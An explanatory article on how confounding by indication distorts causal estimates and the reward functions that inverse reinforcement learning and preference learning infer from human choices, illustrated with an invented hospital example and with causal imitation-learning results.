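# Confounding by indication when values are inferred from human choices

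## What confounding by indication is, and how values are inferred from choices

Confounding by indication is a bias that arises when the reason for choosing an action also affects the outcome, so that an analyst attributes the reason's effect to the action. The term comes from epidemiology, where an indication is a reason to give a treatment. A severe infection, for example, is an indication for an antibiotic. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, so treatment and death tend to be correlated in hospital records. This can happen even when the treatment saves lives.

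The problem extends beyond medicine to systems that infer what people value from records of their choices, because people often act on information that the records leave out. Such a system can conclude that a treatment kills patients and, because doctors kept choosing it, that doctors want their patients to die. Relevant work comes from epidemiologists, who study the effects of actions that people had reasons for taking, and from economists and computer scientists, who study what choices reveal about the people who make them.

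### Reasons to treat

*Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding by indication as the case in which the clinical reason for a treatment is also a prognostic factor, meaning something that predicts the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that reasons to withhold or switch drugs cause the same bias. Its main example is COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Doctors are more likely to prescribe these drugs to patients who already have risk factors for bleeding in the gut, and who therefore bleed more whatever they take. A prescription database will show more bleeding among people on COX-2 inhibitors, and a reader who doesn't know that doctors chose the drug because of this risk may blame the drug for the bleeding. Similarly, insulin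 can look like a cause of heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in the course of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher.

*Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics* traces the bias to good medical practice, in which physicians give more intensive treatment to the patients they think are at higher risk. The better physicians judge risk, the more closely treatment follows it, and the more misleading a raw comparison of treated and untreated patients tends to be.

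The bias can make a treatment look either worse or better than it is. *Confounding by indication*, an online reference entry from Catalog of Bias, illustrates this with influenza vaccines. A review by Remschmidt and colleagues found some form of the problem in 17 of 23 studies. When vaccinated people were in worse health to begin with, a study that ignored this would understate the vaccine's benefit. In the twelve studies of death from any cause that adjusted for such differences, adjustment raised the estimated benefit by 12%. When vaccinated people were healthier than the unvaccinated, the vaccine looked more effective than it was.

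In *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras (2019) collected 117 articles about bias in drug studies that use health databases. Confounding by indication was mentioned in 38 of them, more than any other specific bias. This count does not measure how often the bias has overturned a result.

### Seeing an action and intervening to take it

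A diagram with three arrows captures the structure:

- severity → treatment
- severity → death
- treatment → death

Severity is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the action taken and the outcome. A patient deciding whether to accept the treatment needs to know only its effect on death, represented by the arrow from treatment to death. But the association in the records mixes that effect with what epidemiologists call a backdoor path, which runs from treatment back to severity and from there to death.

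The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes two probabilities of an outcome *y* given an action *a*. P(y | a) is the probability of the outcome among cases where somebody took the action. P(y | do(a)) is its probability when somebody intervenes to set the action, whatever the circumstances would otherwise have led to. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) explains the difference with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain.

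Sood and Shah (2026) give an example in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. Suppose a man is sick on half of all days. He goes to the doctor the next day with probability 80% when sick and 20% when well. Anyone who sees him in the waiting room can infer an 80% probability that he is sick. Now suppose someone pays him $100 to go, whether or not he is sick. If he is in the waiting room, the probability that he is sick is now 50%. The payment leaves his health unchanged but breaks its link to his visit, so the visit is no longer evidence about his health.

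For treatment and outcome, with *u* for the confounder, the two quantities are:

P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(u | a) P(y | a, u)

P(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | a, u)

Both lines average the chance of the outcome for a patient of a given severity who receives a given treatment. They differ only in the weights. The first line weights each severity by how common it is among the people who received the treatment, and the second by how common it is in the whole population. If doctors reserve a drug for the gravely ill, the first average will be close to the death rate of gravely ill patients who take it. This distortion can reverse the sign of an association. In an illustration by Sood and Shah, higher doses of insulin go with higher blood sugar across all patients, but with lower blood sugar among patients with the same type of diabetes.

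Randomisation removes the bias because chance, rather than severity, determines who gets the treatment. The arrow from severity to treatment disappears, P(u | a) equals P(u), and the two formulas give the same answer. This holds even for confounders that nobody has recorded or thought of, which is the great advantage of a trial. However, it holds only on average. Hammad and colleagues note that small trials can end up unbalanced by chance, and that confounding can return if patients drop out of one group faster than the other.

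Where no one has run a trial, analysts adjust for severity by comparing treated with untreated patients of the same severity, then averaging the results over the severities found in the population. This computes the second formula from data. The method requires overlap, meaning that each action must have had some chance of occurring at every level of severity. If doctors always operate on the worst cases, the records contain no untreated patients of that severity, and adjustment can't make up for the missing comparison.

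Adjustment also requires severity to be recorded in the data, and often it isn't. Prada-Ramallal and colleagues list frailty, smoking and over-the-counter medicines among the things that health databases frequently lack. An analyst who adjusts for everything available is assuming no unobserved confounding, which means that the data contain every variable that influences both action and outcome. The data cannot confirm this assumption, so support for it has to come from people who know how the decisions were made. Adjusting for every available variable can also introduce error. Baumeister and colleagues consider whether thiazides, a common type of blood-pressure drug, cause tooth decay. One way they might do so is by drying the mouth, in which case adjusting for dry mouth would remove part of the effect under study.

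Some study designs use the reason for treatment when it was recorded. The Catalog of Bias entry describes a study by Brusselaers and colleagues of proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, and cancer of the oesophagus. People on the drugs had more cancer, but the complaints that led to the prescription might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore grouped patients by whether their complaints raise the risk of cancer, have no known link to it, or go with a lower risk. The excess of cancer appeared in all the groups, which makes the drugs a more likely cause than the complaints. Another option is to compare two drugs that doctors prescribe for the same condition, so that both groups of patients had similar reasons for treatment. Statisticians also use propensity weighting, which is another form of adjustment and shares its limits, and sensitivity analysis and instruments,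 which allow for factors that were not recorded.

### Inferring values from choices

A reward function is a numerical score for states or actions that represents what a person values. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as possible, somebody normally has to write that function. This is easy for chess, where a win is 1, a loss is −1 and a draw is 0. It is harder for cleaning a table, and harder still for being useful to a person over a whole day. But people already act on their values, so a program may be able to recover the values from their actions.

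Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers values from choices by assuming that the observed behaviour roughly maximises some reward function. Economists have used a very similar method, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions. Both differ from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act like a demonstrator and may never represent what the demonstrator wanted. Imitation is often enough while circumstances stay the same, but values are supposed to carry over when circumstances change. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone gives almost no indication of what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners'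 preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, whose engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, note that Russell and others have proposed it as a way for very powerful AI systems to learn human values, and that it appeals partly because any record of human behaviour is a potential source of data.

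To get from actions to values, a learner needs a rule that connects them. Most work uses the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann or multinomial logit rule:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here *s* is the situation, the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person, and Q(s, a) is the value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus whatever reward the person expects to follow from it. The probability of an action rises with its value, and σ sets how sharply. When σ is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action; when σ is very large, the choice is close to random. With two options whose values differ by exactly σ, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3σ about 95%. To infer values from choices, the learner tries out candidate reward functions, computes how probable each would make the recorded choices, and favours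 those that make them most probable.

Human choices can look random because people make slips, but economists usually explain the randomness by information the observer lacks. In the derivation that Rawat and Rust set out, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has an extra reward that the person can see and the observer cannot, and if these extras follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. The standard rule therefore allows for hidden information, meaning anything the person knew when choosing that the learner's data do not contain. But it assumes that the extras average zero in every recorded situation and don't affect what happens next, which depends only on the recorded situation and the action. In the medical diagram, such a hidden factor would have an arrow to the action but none to the outcome, whereas severity has arrows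 to both. The usual derivation of the softmax rule thus assumes there is no confounding by indication.

The problem arises in Q, because the value of an action includes its expected consequences. The learner therefore needs a model of what each action leads to, and a common approach is to estimate it from the same records and assume the person believed it. A doctor considers what the treatment would do for a patient this ill, but if the records omit severity, the learner can estimate only P(y | a), the death rate among people who got the treatment.

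Demonstrations of this kind, by doctors or drivers or anyone else at work, are one of three settings in which engineers infer values. In a second, people read two responses from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Each such mark is a preference label, and engineers use large numbers of them to train a reward model, a network that scores responses and whose scores then steer the language model's own training. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry rule:

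P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is the softmax rule with two options and σ set to 1. The remaining setting is the recommender system, which selects videos, products or news for each user, and whose operators read preferences off clicks, purchases and viewing time.

The person may know more than the learner in any of these settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper on reward learning, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025)

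## A worked example: how a hidden reason becomes a false value

This invented example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same infection, severe in 600 of them and mild in 400. The doctors can tell the two apart at the bedside, but the hospital's records don't include severity. The doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Without treatment, a severe patient has a 50% risk of death and a mild patient a 2% risk. Treatment lowers these risks to 30% and 1%.

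| Group | Patients | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 540 | 162 |
| Severe, untreated | 60 | 30 |
| Mild, treated | 40 | 0.4 |
| Mild, untreated | 360 | 7.2 |

Someone who has only the records sees 580 treated patients and 420 untreated ones:

P(death | treated) = 162.4 / 580 = 28.0%

P(death | untreated) = 37.2 / 420 = 8.9%

Treatment therefore goes with 19.1 percentage points more death, although it lowers the risk for every single patient. Averaging over the whole population instead gives the true risks:

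P(death | do(treat)) = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1% = 18.4%

P(death | do(not treat)) = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 2% = 30.8%

Treating everyone would cut the death rate by 12.4 percentage points. The raw comparison makes treatment look harmful because severe patients make up 93% of the treated group and only 14% of the untreated group.

### What the doctors value

Suppose the doctors' reward function has two parts. A death counts as −*w*, and giving the treatment counts as −*c*, which stands for side effects, expense and effort. With two options and σ set to 1, the softmax rule reduces to

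ln(P(treat) / P(not treat)) = *w* × *b* − *c*

where *b* is the amount by which the doctor expects treatment to lower the patient's risk of death. The left side is the log odds of treatment, which is zero when doctors treat half the patients and positive when they treat more than half. Because σ is fixed, *w* reflects both how much the doctors care about survival and how consistently they act on it.

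An analyst whose data include severity can write one equation for each kind of patient. A 90% treatment rate means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197. A 10% rate gives −2.197.

Severe: 2.197 = 0.20*w* − *c*

Mild: −2.197 = 0.01*w* − *c*

Subtracting the second from the first gives 4.394 = 0.19*w*, so *w* is about 23.1 and *c* about 2.4. The ratio *c*/*w* means that these doctors think treatment is worth giving when it cuts the risk of death by more than about 10.5 percentage points. They want their patients to live, and they don't want to treat people who would almost certainly recover anyway.

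This kind of inference can work well, even when the doctors are unsure. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor who treats a patient for a heart attack whenever the probability of one passes some threshold. The threshold reflects how the doctor weighs a needless treatment against a missed heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can find the threshold from observed decisions, and needs fewer of them when more patients fall close to it. If every case were clear-cut, all doctors would act alike and their choices wouldn't reveal how they weigh the two errors. But the proof assumes that the learner knows what the doctor saw, so that both share the same uncertainty. In the hospital example, the doctors know something that the learner doesn't.

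### Learner A knows the goal

Learner A's designers tell it to minimise deaths and leave it to estimate the effect of treatment from the records. It sees that 28.0% of treated patients died, compared with 8.9% of untreated patients, so it withholds treatment from everyone. About 308 patients then die, compared with about 200 when the doctors chose whom to treat and 184 if everyone had been treated.

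Simple imitation would have done less harm. A program that copied the doctors without seeing severity would treat a random 58% of patients, and about 236 would die. Imitation loses the doctors' knowledge of whom to treat, but learner A also mistakes the results of that knowledge for evidence against the treatment. Learner A's values are correct throughout, so this is the ordinary epidemiological error, here used to make a decision.

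### Learner B knows the effect

Suppose instead that someone has run a trial, and learner B starts with the true average effect, *b* = 0.124. Its task is to infer what the doctors want. Since all patients look the same in the records, it has only the overall treatment rate to work with. The log odds are ln(580/420) = 0.323, so

0.323 = 0.124*w* − *c*

This is one equation with two unknowns. If B's designers assume that treatment costs nothing (*c* = 0), *w* comes out at about 2.6, which has the right sign but is only a ninth of the true value.

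According to B, the doctors withheld a free treatment from 42% of patients, even though it would have cut each patient's risk of death by 12.4 points. The model can explain that only as noise, so it infers that the doctors care about survival, but either weakly or unreliably. In fact they were selective, treating 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. With *w* at 2.6, the formula predicts 63% and 51%.

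The assumption of zero cost causes much of the error here. If B's designers had supplied the true *c* of 2.4, B would have estimated *w* at 22.2, which is close to the true value. The mistake would have been easy to catch if the data had included severity, because the best-fitting *w* of about 10.2 would predict treatment for 53% of mild patients, an obvious misfit. Without severity, a *w* of 2.6 reproduces the overall treatment rate of 58% exactly, so nothing looks wrong. The main problem with omitting severity is therefore that B can't distinguish reluctance to treat from noise, or detect when it has confused the two.

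The small remaining gap between 22.2 and 23.1 comes from a different effect, which shrinks coefficients but never reverses their signs. The two-option softmax rule is logistic regression, and Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* that leaving out a relevant variable shrinks the remaining coefficients towards zero, even when the omitted variable is unrelated to the others. In her simulations, leaving out an unrelated variable reduced the average estimate of a coefficient whose true value was 1 to 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61, depending on how strongly the omitted variable influenced the outcome.

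Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives a more everyday example. Shoppers want cold drinks on warm days, but the sales data don't include the temperature. A model of their tastes may attribute their choices to some other variable that happened to track the weather. It may also estimate tastes in general with less certainty, or assign the drinks closer values so that noise can explain the switching between them. Learner B's small *w* has this last effect, making treating and not treating look closer in value than they are.

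In this hospital, B's mistake would cause no extra deaths. B would treat everyone, and 184 patients would die, fewer than under the doctors. But B would also treat an extra 360 mild patients to prevent 3.6 deaths, which isn't worth it by the doctors' standards. The error would matter more if someone used B's *w* to weigh survival against other goods on the same scale, since each death would count for a ninth of what it should.

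### Learner C knows neither

Learner C has to get both the effects and the goal from the records. It estimates *b* as 8.9% − 28.0%, or −0.191, and assumes that the doctors believed the same. The treatment rate hasn't changed, so

0.323 = −0.191*w* − *c*

With *c* at zero, *w* is about −1.7. C estimates that treatment kills patients, and the doctors gave it more often than not, so C infers that the doctors want their patients to die.

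The designers might find this absurd and insist that doctors value survival as much as they really do. With *w* held at 23.1, *c* has to be about −4.8. A negative cost is a liking for treatment itself, in this case one strong enough to outweigh a 20-point increase in the risk of death. Other combinations fit just as well, but wherever *w* is zero or above, *c* must be below −0.32. As long as C trusts its estimate of the effect and assumes that the doctors shared it, it has to credit them with a wish for death, a taste for treating people, or some of each. (A learner that allowed for mistakes could also decide that the doctors were wrong about the drug, which would be unfair to them in a different way.)

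C would make fairly good treatment decisions in this hospital. It infers that treatment kills and that killing is the aim, so it treats everyone. The two errors cancel as long as C faces the same decision, but not when it gets reliable information about a new one. If a trial showed that a new drug saves lives, the version of C with *w* at −1.7 would advise against it. If a trial showed that a drug raises the risk of death by 10 points, the version with *c* at −4.8 would predict that the doctors prescribe it 92% of the time.

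*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with the same two steps. It estimates from medical records what each treatment would do to a patient, then infers how much weight the doctors put on each result. The method is much more careful than learner C because it corrects for everything in the patient's recorded history, but it still assumes there are no hidden confounders, which the researchers state openly. They tested whether it recovers the right weights in a simulation where doctors acted only on variables in the data. Its success there is good evidence that it handles recorded reasons for treatment, but the simulation did not test unrecorded ones. They also remark that their causal assumptions do not constrain the step that infers values. This is true in the sense that the step will run on any estimates of the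 effects, including badly wrong ones, which is how learner C arrived at −1.7.

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), Zeng, Li and colleagues likewise fit a model of the world first and a reward function second, and they mention clinical decisions as a possible use. They warn that errors in the world model can compound errors in the rewards, but prove that this problem shrinks as the data come to cover the situations and actions that the expert encounters. The hospital records have good coverage of both actions, with hundreds of examples. But Zeng, Li and colleagues assume in the proof that what happens next depends only on the recorded situation and the action, and here it also depends on severity.

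### Why more records don't help

With 1,000 patients, the 19.1-point difference in death rates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14.6 to 23.7 points. With a million patients from the same hospital, the interval would be about 19.0 to 19.3. The extra data would strengthen learner A's conclusion that treatment kills, and would reduce the uncertainty around learner C's *w* of −1.7 and learner B's *w* of 2.6.

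Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that no sample, however large, would solve it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that such problems are often the main difficulty in empirical work, and that the remedy is better data rather than more of it. He also gives a way to calculate what can be concluded from records without assuming anything about how people chose. In the hospital's records, 162.4 of the 580 treated patients died. Anywhere from none to all of the other 420 might have died under treatment, so if the doctors had treated everyone, the death rate would have been between 16.2% and 58.2%. By the same reasoning, the death rate if they had treated no one would have been between 3.7% and 61.7%.

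The true values of 18.4% and 30.8% both fall inside these ranges, but the ranges are also consistent with the treatment preventing up to 45.5 deaths per hundred patients or causing up to 54.5. A larger sample would estimate the ends of the ranges more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together. With two actions and two possible outcomes, the range for the effect is always 100 percentage points wide, so it always includes zero.

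Recording each patient's severity would solve the whole problem, while a randomised trial would solve only half of it. The trial would give learner C the true average effect of 12.4 points. Like learner B, C would then have the right facts about the drug but no way to tell a reluctant doctor from an erratic one. The trial data would reveal nothing about what doctors want, because treatments would be assigned at random.

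### The idea in alignment writing

In writing on AI alignment, the point goes back to Steinhardt and Evans. They list three things that can lead a model to infer the wrong values if it gets them wrong: the actions available to a person, the information they had, and the long-term plans they were following. They observe that someone may know more than we think, as the doctors in the example do, in which case a plan that looks irrational "might actually be optimal for reasons that we fail to appreciate".

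They make this point in a sentence and spend more time on the reverse case, where a person knows less than the model assumes. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person is fully informed can't explain the trip by a wish for a drink, so it infers something else, such as a fondness for walking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already written a program for cases like this. In one, a simulated person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, and the noodle shop that might explain the detour is closed. The program infers tastes and beliefs together. The detour suggests a liking for noodles if the person probably thought the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if the person knew it was closed.

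The café case is easier. The learner has data showing that the café is closed, so it can model what the person would have done if they mistakenly believed it was open. Learner C's data don't include severity, so it can't model what the doctors knew about severity unless its designers included a variable for it.

Steinhardt and Evans also warn that mistakes like these are easy to make when a learner's only incentive is to predict the actions in its own data. Learners B and C make them even though both reproduce the doctors' 58% treatment rate perfectly. Steinhardt suggests judging inferred values by how well they predict behaviour across many different situations. In the example, a ward that admitted only mild cases would be enough to reveal the mistakes. The doctors there treat 10% of patients, but learner B would predict 51%, and learner C either 50% or 99%, depending on which of its two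 accounts of the doctors it had adopted. To run this test, someone would have to know to look for such a ward and know that its cases were mild.

Skalse and Abate later studied the general problem mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They show that when a learner's assumptions about how values lead to behaviour are even very slightly wrong, its inferred reward function can be very far from the true one. The assumptions they consider include what each action leads to, which is where learner C goes wrong. Their result shows only that large errors are possible, so most real errors could still be small.

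### How selective the doctors have to be

The hospital's numbers are also invented, and less extreme numbers would have given a less extreme result. The table below keeps the patients and the drug the same and changes only how sharply the doctors distinguish between severe and mild cases.

| Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated | Apparent effect of treatment on deaths |
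|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18.4% | 30.8% | −12.4 points |
| 60% | 40% | 21.1% | 26.0% | −4.9 points |
| 70% | 30% | 23.6% | 20.8% | +2.8 points |
| 80% | 20% | 25.9% | 15.1% | +10.8 points |
| 90% | 10% | 28.0% | 8.9% | +19.1 points |

When the doctors ignore severity, the records show correctly how useful the treatment is. As they pay more attention to severity, the treatment first looks less useful than it is, and then harmful once they treat about two-thirds of severe patients and one-third of mild ones. Past that point, the better the doctors are at picking out the patients who need treatment, the worse their motives look to learner C. No derivation can settle how often real decisions fall beyond that point, because that depends on how selective people are in practice and how much of what they know goes into the records.

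## What can be recovered in principle when information is hidden

Learner C went wrong because the hospital's records omitted one variable. Some gaps do much less harm, and researchers in causal inference have worked out which ones a learner can tolerate. Their guarantees mostly concern the learner's performance. Recovering what the person values is harder, and part of that difficulty would remain even if nothing were hidden.

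### A driver who can see the tail light

Researchers have filmed motorway traffic from drones, and a program could try to learn to drive from the footage. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that drivers watch the tail lights of the car in front, which the drones don't record. The footage gives the speed and position of both cars but omits one of the driver's reasons for slowing down.

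Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the example to three binary variables:

- *U* is 1 if the car in front is slowing down and 0 if it isn't, with equal probability.
- *X* is 1 if the driver accelerates. The driver does so exactly when the car in front isn't slowing, so *X* = not *U*.
- *Y* is 1 if the driver ends up at a good distance, which happens when exactly one of *X* and *U* is 1. In symbols, *Y* = *X* xor *U*.

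A good distance is worth α, a positive number. The driver always achieves it and so earns α every time. A program that copies the driver without seeing the tail light can only reproduce how often the driver accelerates, so it accelerates at random half the time and earns 0.5α on average.

IRL does no better, and it also overestimates how well its policy (a rule for choosing actions) performs. The learner estimates the effect of each action from the footage, where the distance came out right every time the driver accelerated and every time the driver held back. It therefore calculates that either action always works, and it rates every possible policy at α, equal to the expert. In fact, always accelerating earns 0.5α, because the car in front is slowing down half the time. Every other policy that ignores the tail light also earns 0.5α, so a better learning method could have revealed the gap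 with the expert but not closed it.

### When copying is safe

Without any information about the reward function, a learner can't work out how good any policy is, even from unlimited footage, because α could be negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does well, and ask when a program can match the demonstrator's results without being given the demonstrator's goal.

In a causal diagram, the backdoor paths are those that still connect the action to the outcome after the arrows leading out of the action are deleted. The imitation backdoor condition holds if the learner can observe a set of variables that blocks all of these paths. A learner that copies the person's choices given those variables will then get the same distribution of outcomes as the person, whatever the reward function.

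In the driving example, one path runs from acceleration back to the tail light and then to the outcome. Nothing the learner observes blocks this path, so the condition fails. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not otherwise affect the outcome, the path would disappear. A program could then safely copy the driver's behaviour at each speed and position, even without seeing the tail light. More generally, copying remains safe when a hidden reason affects the outcome only through the action or through something else the learner can see.

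The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that when it fails, no method of copying works in every world that fits the diagram, though one may work in some of them. Zhang and colleagues show that the particular data sometimes allow a match that the diagram alone can't guarantee. The hospital fails the condition because of severity, which is why copying the doctors' overall treatment rate there led to more deaths.

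When a person takes several actions in a row, the learner can sometimes copy an early one badly without affecting the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of the condition in which each action must either pass the test or have no effect on the outcome once the learner has taken its later actions. They also show that using every recorded variable can be worse than using a well-chosen few. Some variables are caused by both a hidden reason and something else that affects the outcome, and holding such a variable fixed creates a new link between its causes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) presents algorithms for longer tasks based on the same criterion.

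Even when a learner can calculate the exact effect of each action from the records, it may be unable to match the expert. In a case described by Zhang and colleagues, no policy available to such a learner earns more than half of what the expert earns. The expert does better by choosing actions to suit a circumstance hidden from the learner, which knows only each action's average effect.

All of this depends on drawing the diagram correctly, including the arrows from unrecorded variables, and nobody can confirm from the data that it is correct.

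### What causal IRL guarantees

Copying can at best equal the demonstrator. IRL can do better if the learner knows something about the reward function in advance, such as that more of *Y* is better. Bareinboim and colleagues present it as a game:

ν = min over π, max over R, of { E[R(*Y*)] − E[R(*Y*) | do(π)] }

The first term is the demonstrator's average reward and the second is the learner's. The learner picks a policy π, and an imagined opponent picks the reward function R from a list of candidates to make the learner do as badly as possible relative to the demonstrator. If ν is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward function on the list. In an example with nothing hidden, accelerating is always right, but the driver does it only 90% of the time and earns 0.9α. The learner infers that it should always accelerate and earns α.

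The second term is an interventional quantity. With the tail light hidden, a naive learner replaces it with what it saw in the footage, finds a gap of zero for every policy, and stops. The remedy is to consider only policies that respond to a minimal set of variables, meaning a set that satisfies the imitation backdoor condition but would fail it if any variable were dropped. For a single action *x* and a set of variables *z*, the learner can then calculate the results of any such policy:

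P(y | do(π)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_x π(x | z) P(y | x, z)

This is the earlier adjustment formula with the learner's own policy in place of a fixed action. The set has to be minimal because IRL tries out new behaviour, whereas copying only reproduces what already happened. An extra variable may be harmless to copy from but connected to the outcome by a hidden path, and then the records aren't enough to tell what would happen if the learner responded to it differently. In 2023, Ruan and others had already studied a more general search over all policies whose results can be determined from the records.

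The opponent chooses the reward function least favourable to the learner, which needn't resemble what the demonstrator wanted. Causal IRL can therefore produce a policy that performs well by the demonstrator's standards without identifying those standards. That may be enough for a self-driving car, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what doctors value.

When hidden factors can affect an expert's actions, the rewards and what happens next, there is no guarantee that a learner can even match the expert's performance. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues prove this for repeated decisions in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. For any set of records in which every action sometimes occurs, there is a possible world that fits the records perfectly but where every policy open to the learner does worse than the expert.

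The proof uses the worst value in a range like the one Manski's method gave for the hospital. The hospital's records show only that at least 41.8% of patients would survive if everyone got the treatment and at least 38.3% if nobody did, whereas 80.0% survived under the doctors' choices. A learner with only those records can't be sure that any policy available to it would match the doctors' rate.

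Some cases are intermediate. When hidden factors affect only the rewards, or only what happens next, Ruan and colleagues can sometimes find a policy whose worst-case gap is zero or less, and so comes with a guarantee. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what the expert could see from noise hidden from both expert and learner, and uses the earlier history as an instrument to deal with the noise.

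### Intended actions as evidence

The person who knew the hidden information is often still available. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl proposed in 2015 that a learner should ask what that person is about to do and treat the answer as evidence of what they know. Their paper illustrates this with the example of an unscrupulous casino.

The casino has found that sober gamblers avoid blinking slot machines and drunk ones are drawn to them. It arranges its machines in pairs, one blinking and one not, and sets the odds so that gamblers who follow these habits win less often. A gambler arrives at one of the two machines and either stays or switches to the other. The four situations below are equally common.

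| Gambler and machine | What the gambler does by habit | Chance of winning by staying | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, quiet machine | Stays | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking machine | Switches | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, quiet machine | Switches | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking machine | Stays | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers at a casino who follow their habits win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so state inspectors run a randomised trial in which a coin decides whether each player stays or switches. Both options pay exactly 30%, so the casino passes. A learning algorithm that tries both options and tracks their payouts has no basis for choosing between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that with Thompson sampling, a standard method, the total shortfall against the best strategy grows at a constant rate, however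 long the algorithm runs.

The gamblers' best strategy is to notice what they are about to do and do the opposite, which wins 45% of the time. They don't need to know why they are drawn to a machine, or even that the lights and the drink matter. Their intention is informative because the same hidden factors determine both the intention and the odds.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that takes the person's intention into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because a policy with access to the intention need not use it. The two are equally good when there is no unobserved confounding, since the intention then reveals nothing about the outcome. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) extends the inequality to a wider class of actions.

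The method would help in the hospital. Suppose that researchers asked the doctors what they would do for each patient and then assigned treatment at random. These would be the death rates:

| | With treatment | Without treatment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors would treat | 28.0% | 46.7% | 18.7 points |
| Patients the doctors would not treat | 5.1% | 8.9% | 3.7 points |

Learner B, which had only the average benefit, couldn't tell selective doctors from erratic ones. The table shows the difference, because both groups would have benefited equally if the doctors had treated people haphazardly. It is also strong evidence against learner C's idea that the doctors want their patients to die, since the doctors choose the patients whom the drug helps most.

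When there are only two actions, combining an ordinary trial with the original records gives these figures without asking anyone. In the trial, 30.8% of untreated patients die. This is an average over the patients whom doctors would normally treat and those they would leave untreated. The records give a death rate of 8.9% for the patients left untreated, so the other 58% must have an untreated death rate of 46.7%. The method requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of patients, treated by doctors with the same habits.

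The main practical obstacle is that someone has to overrule the person's choice some of the time. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. It proposes recording whether patients take the treatment they are assigned, which gives a partial view of the same hidden differences. The original method also needs the person to stay involved. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that human intuition should be kept "in the loop" for as long as the person has relevant information, even after the system has finished learning. This means the system can't work entirely alone, but they describe a compromise in which it consults the person only for a limited share of the time.

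### Error or hidden knowledge

To distinguish the gamblers' money-losing habits from the doctors' life-saving judgement, the learner needed recorded outcomes and some actions decided by chance rather than by the person, but most records of behaviour don't include both.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the records omit something the doctors used. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly. If the records omit blood pressure, the patients look identical in the data, but 75% get B and 25% get A. A standard IRL program infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. Under the softmax rule, odds of 3 to 1 imply that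 B is worth about 1.1σ more than A for every patient. A system that acted on this would give B to everyone, including the quarter of patients who need A.

The other explanation is that the doctors knew something the records left out. This fits the data as well as the explanation that the doctors erred, and Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the two depends on whether one trusts the records to be complete or trusts the doctors' decisions. They trust the doctors, and on that assumption they estimate how much information must be missing from the records for the decisions to make sense.

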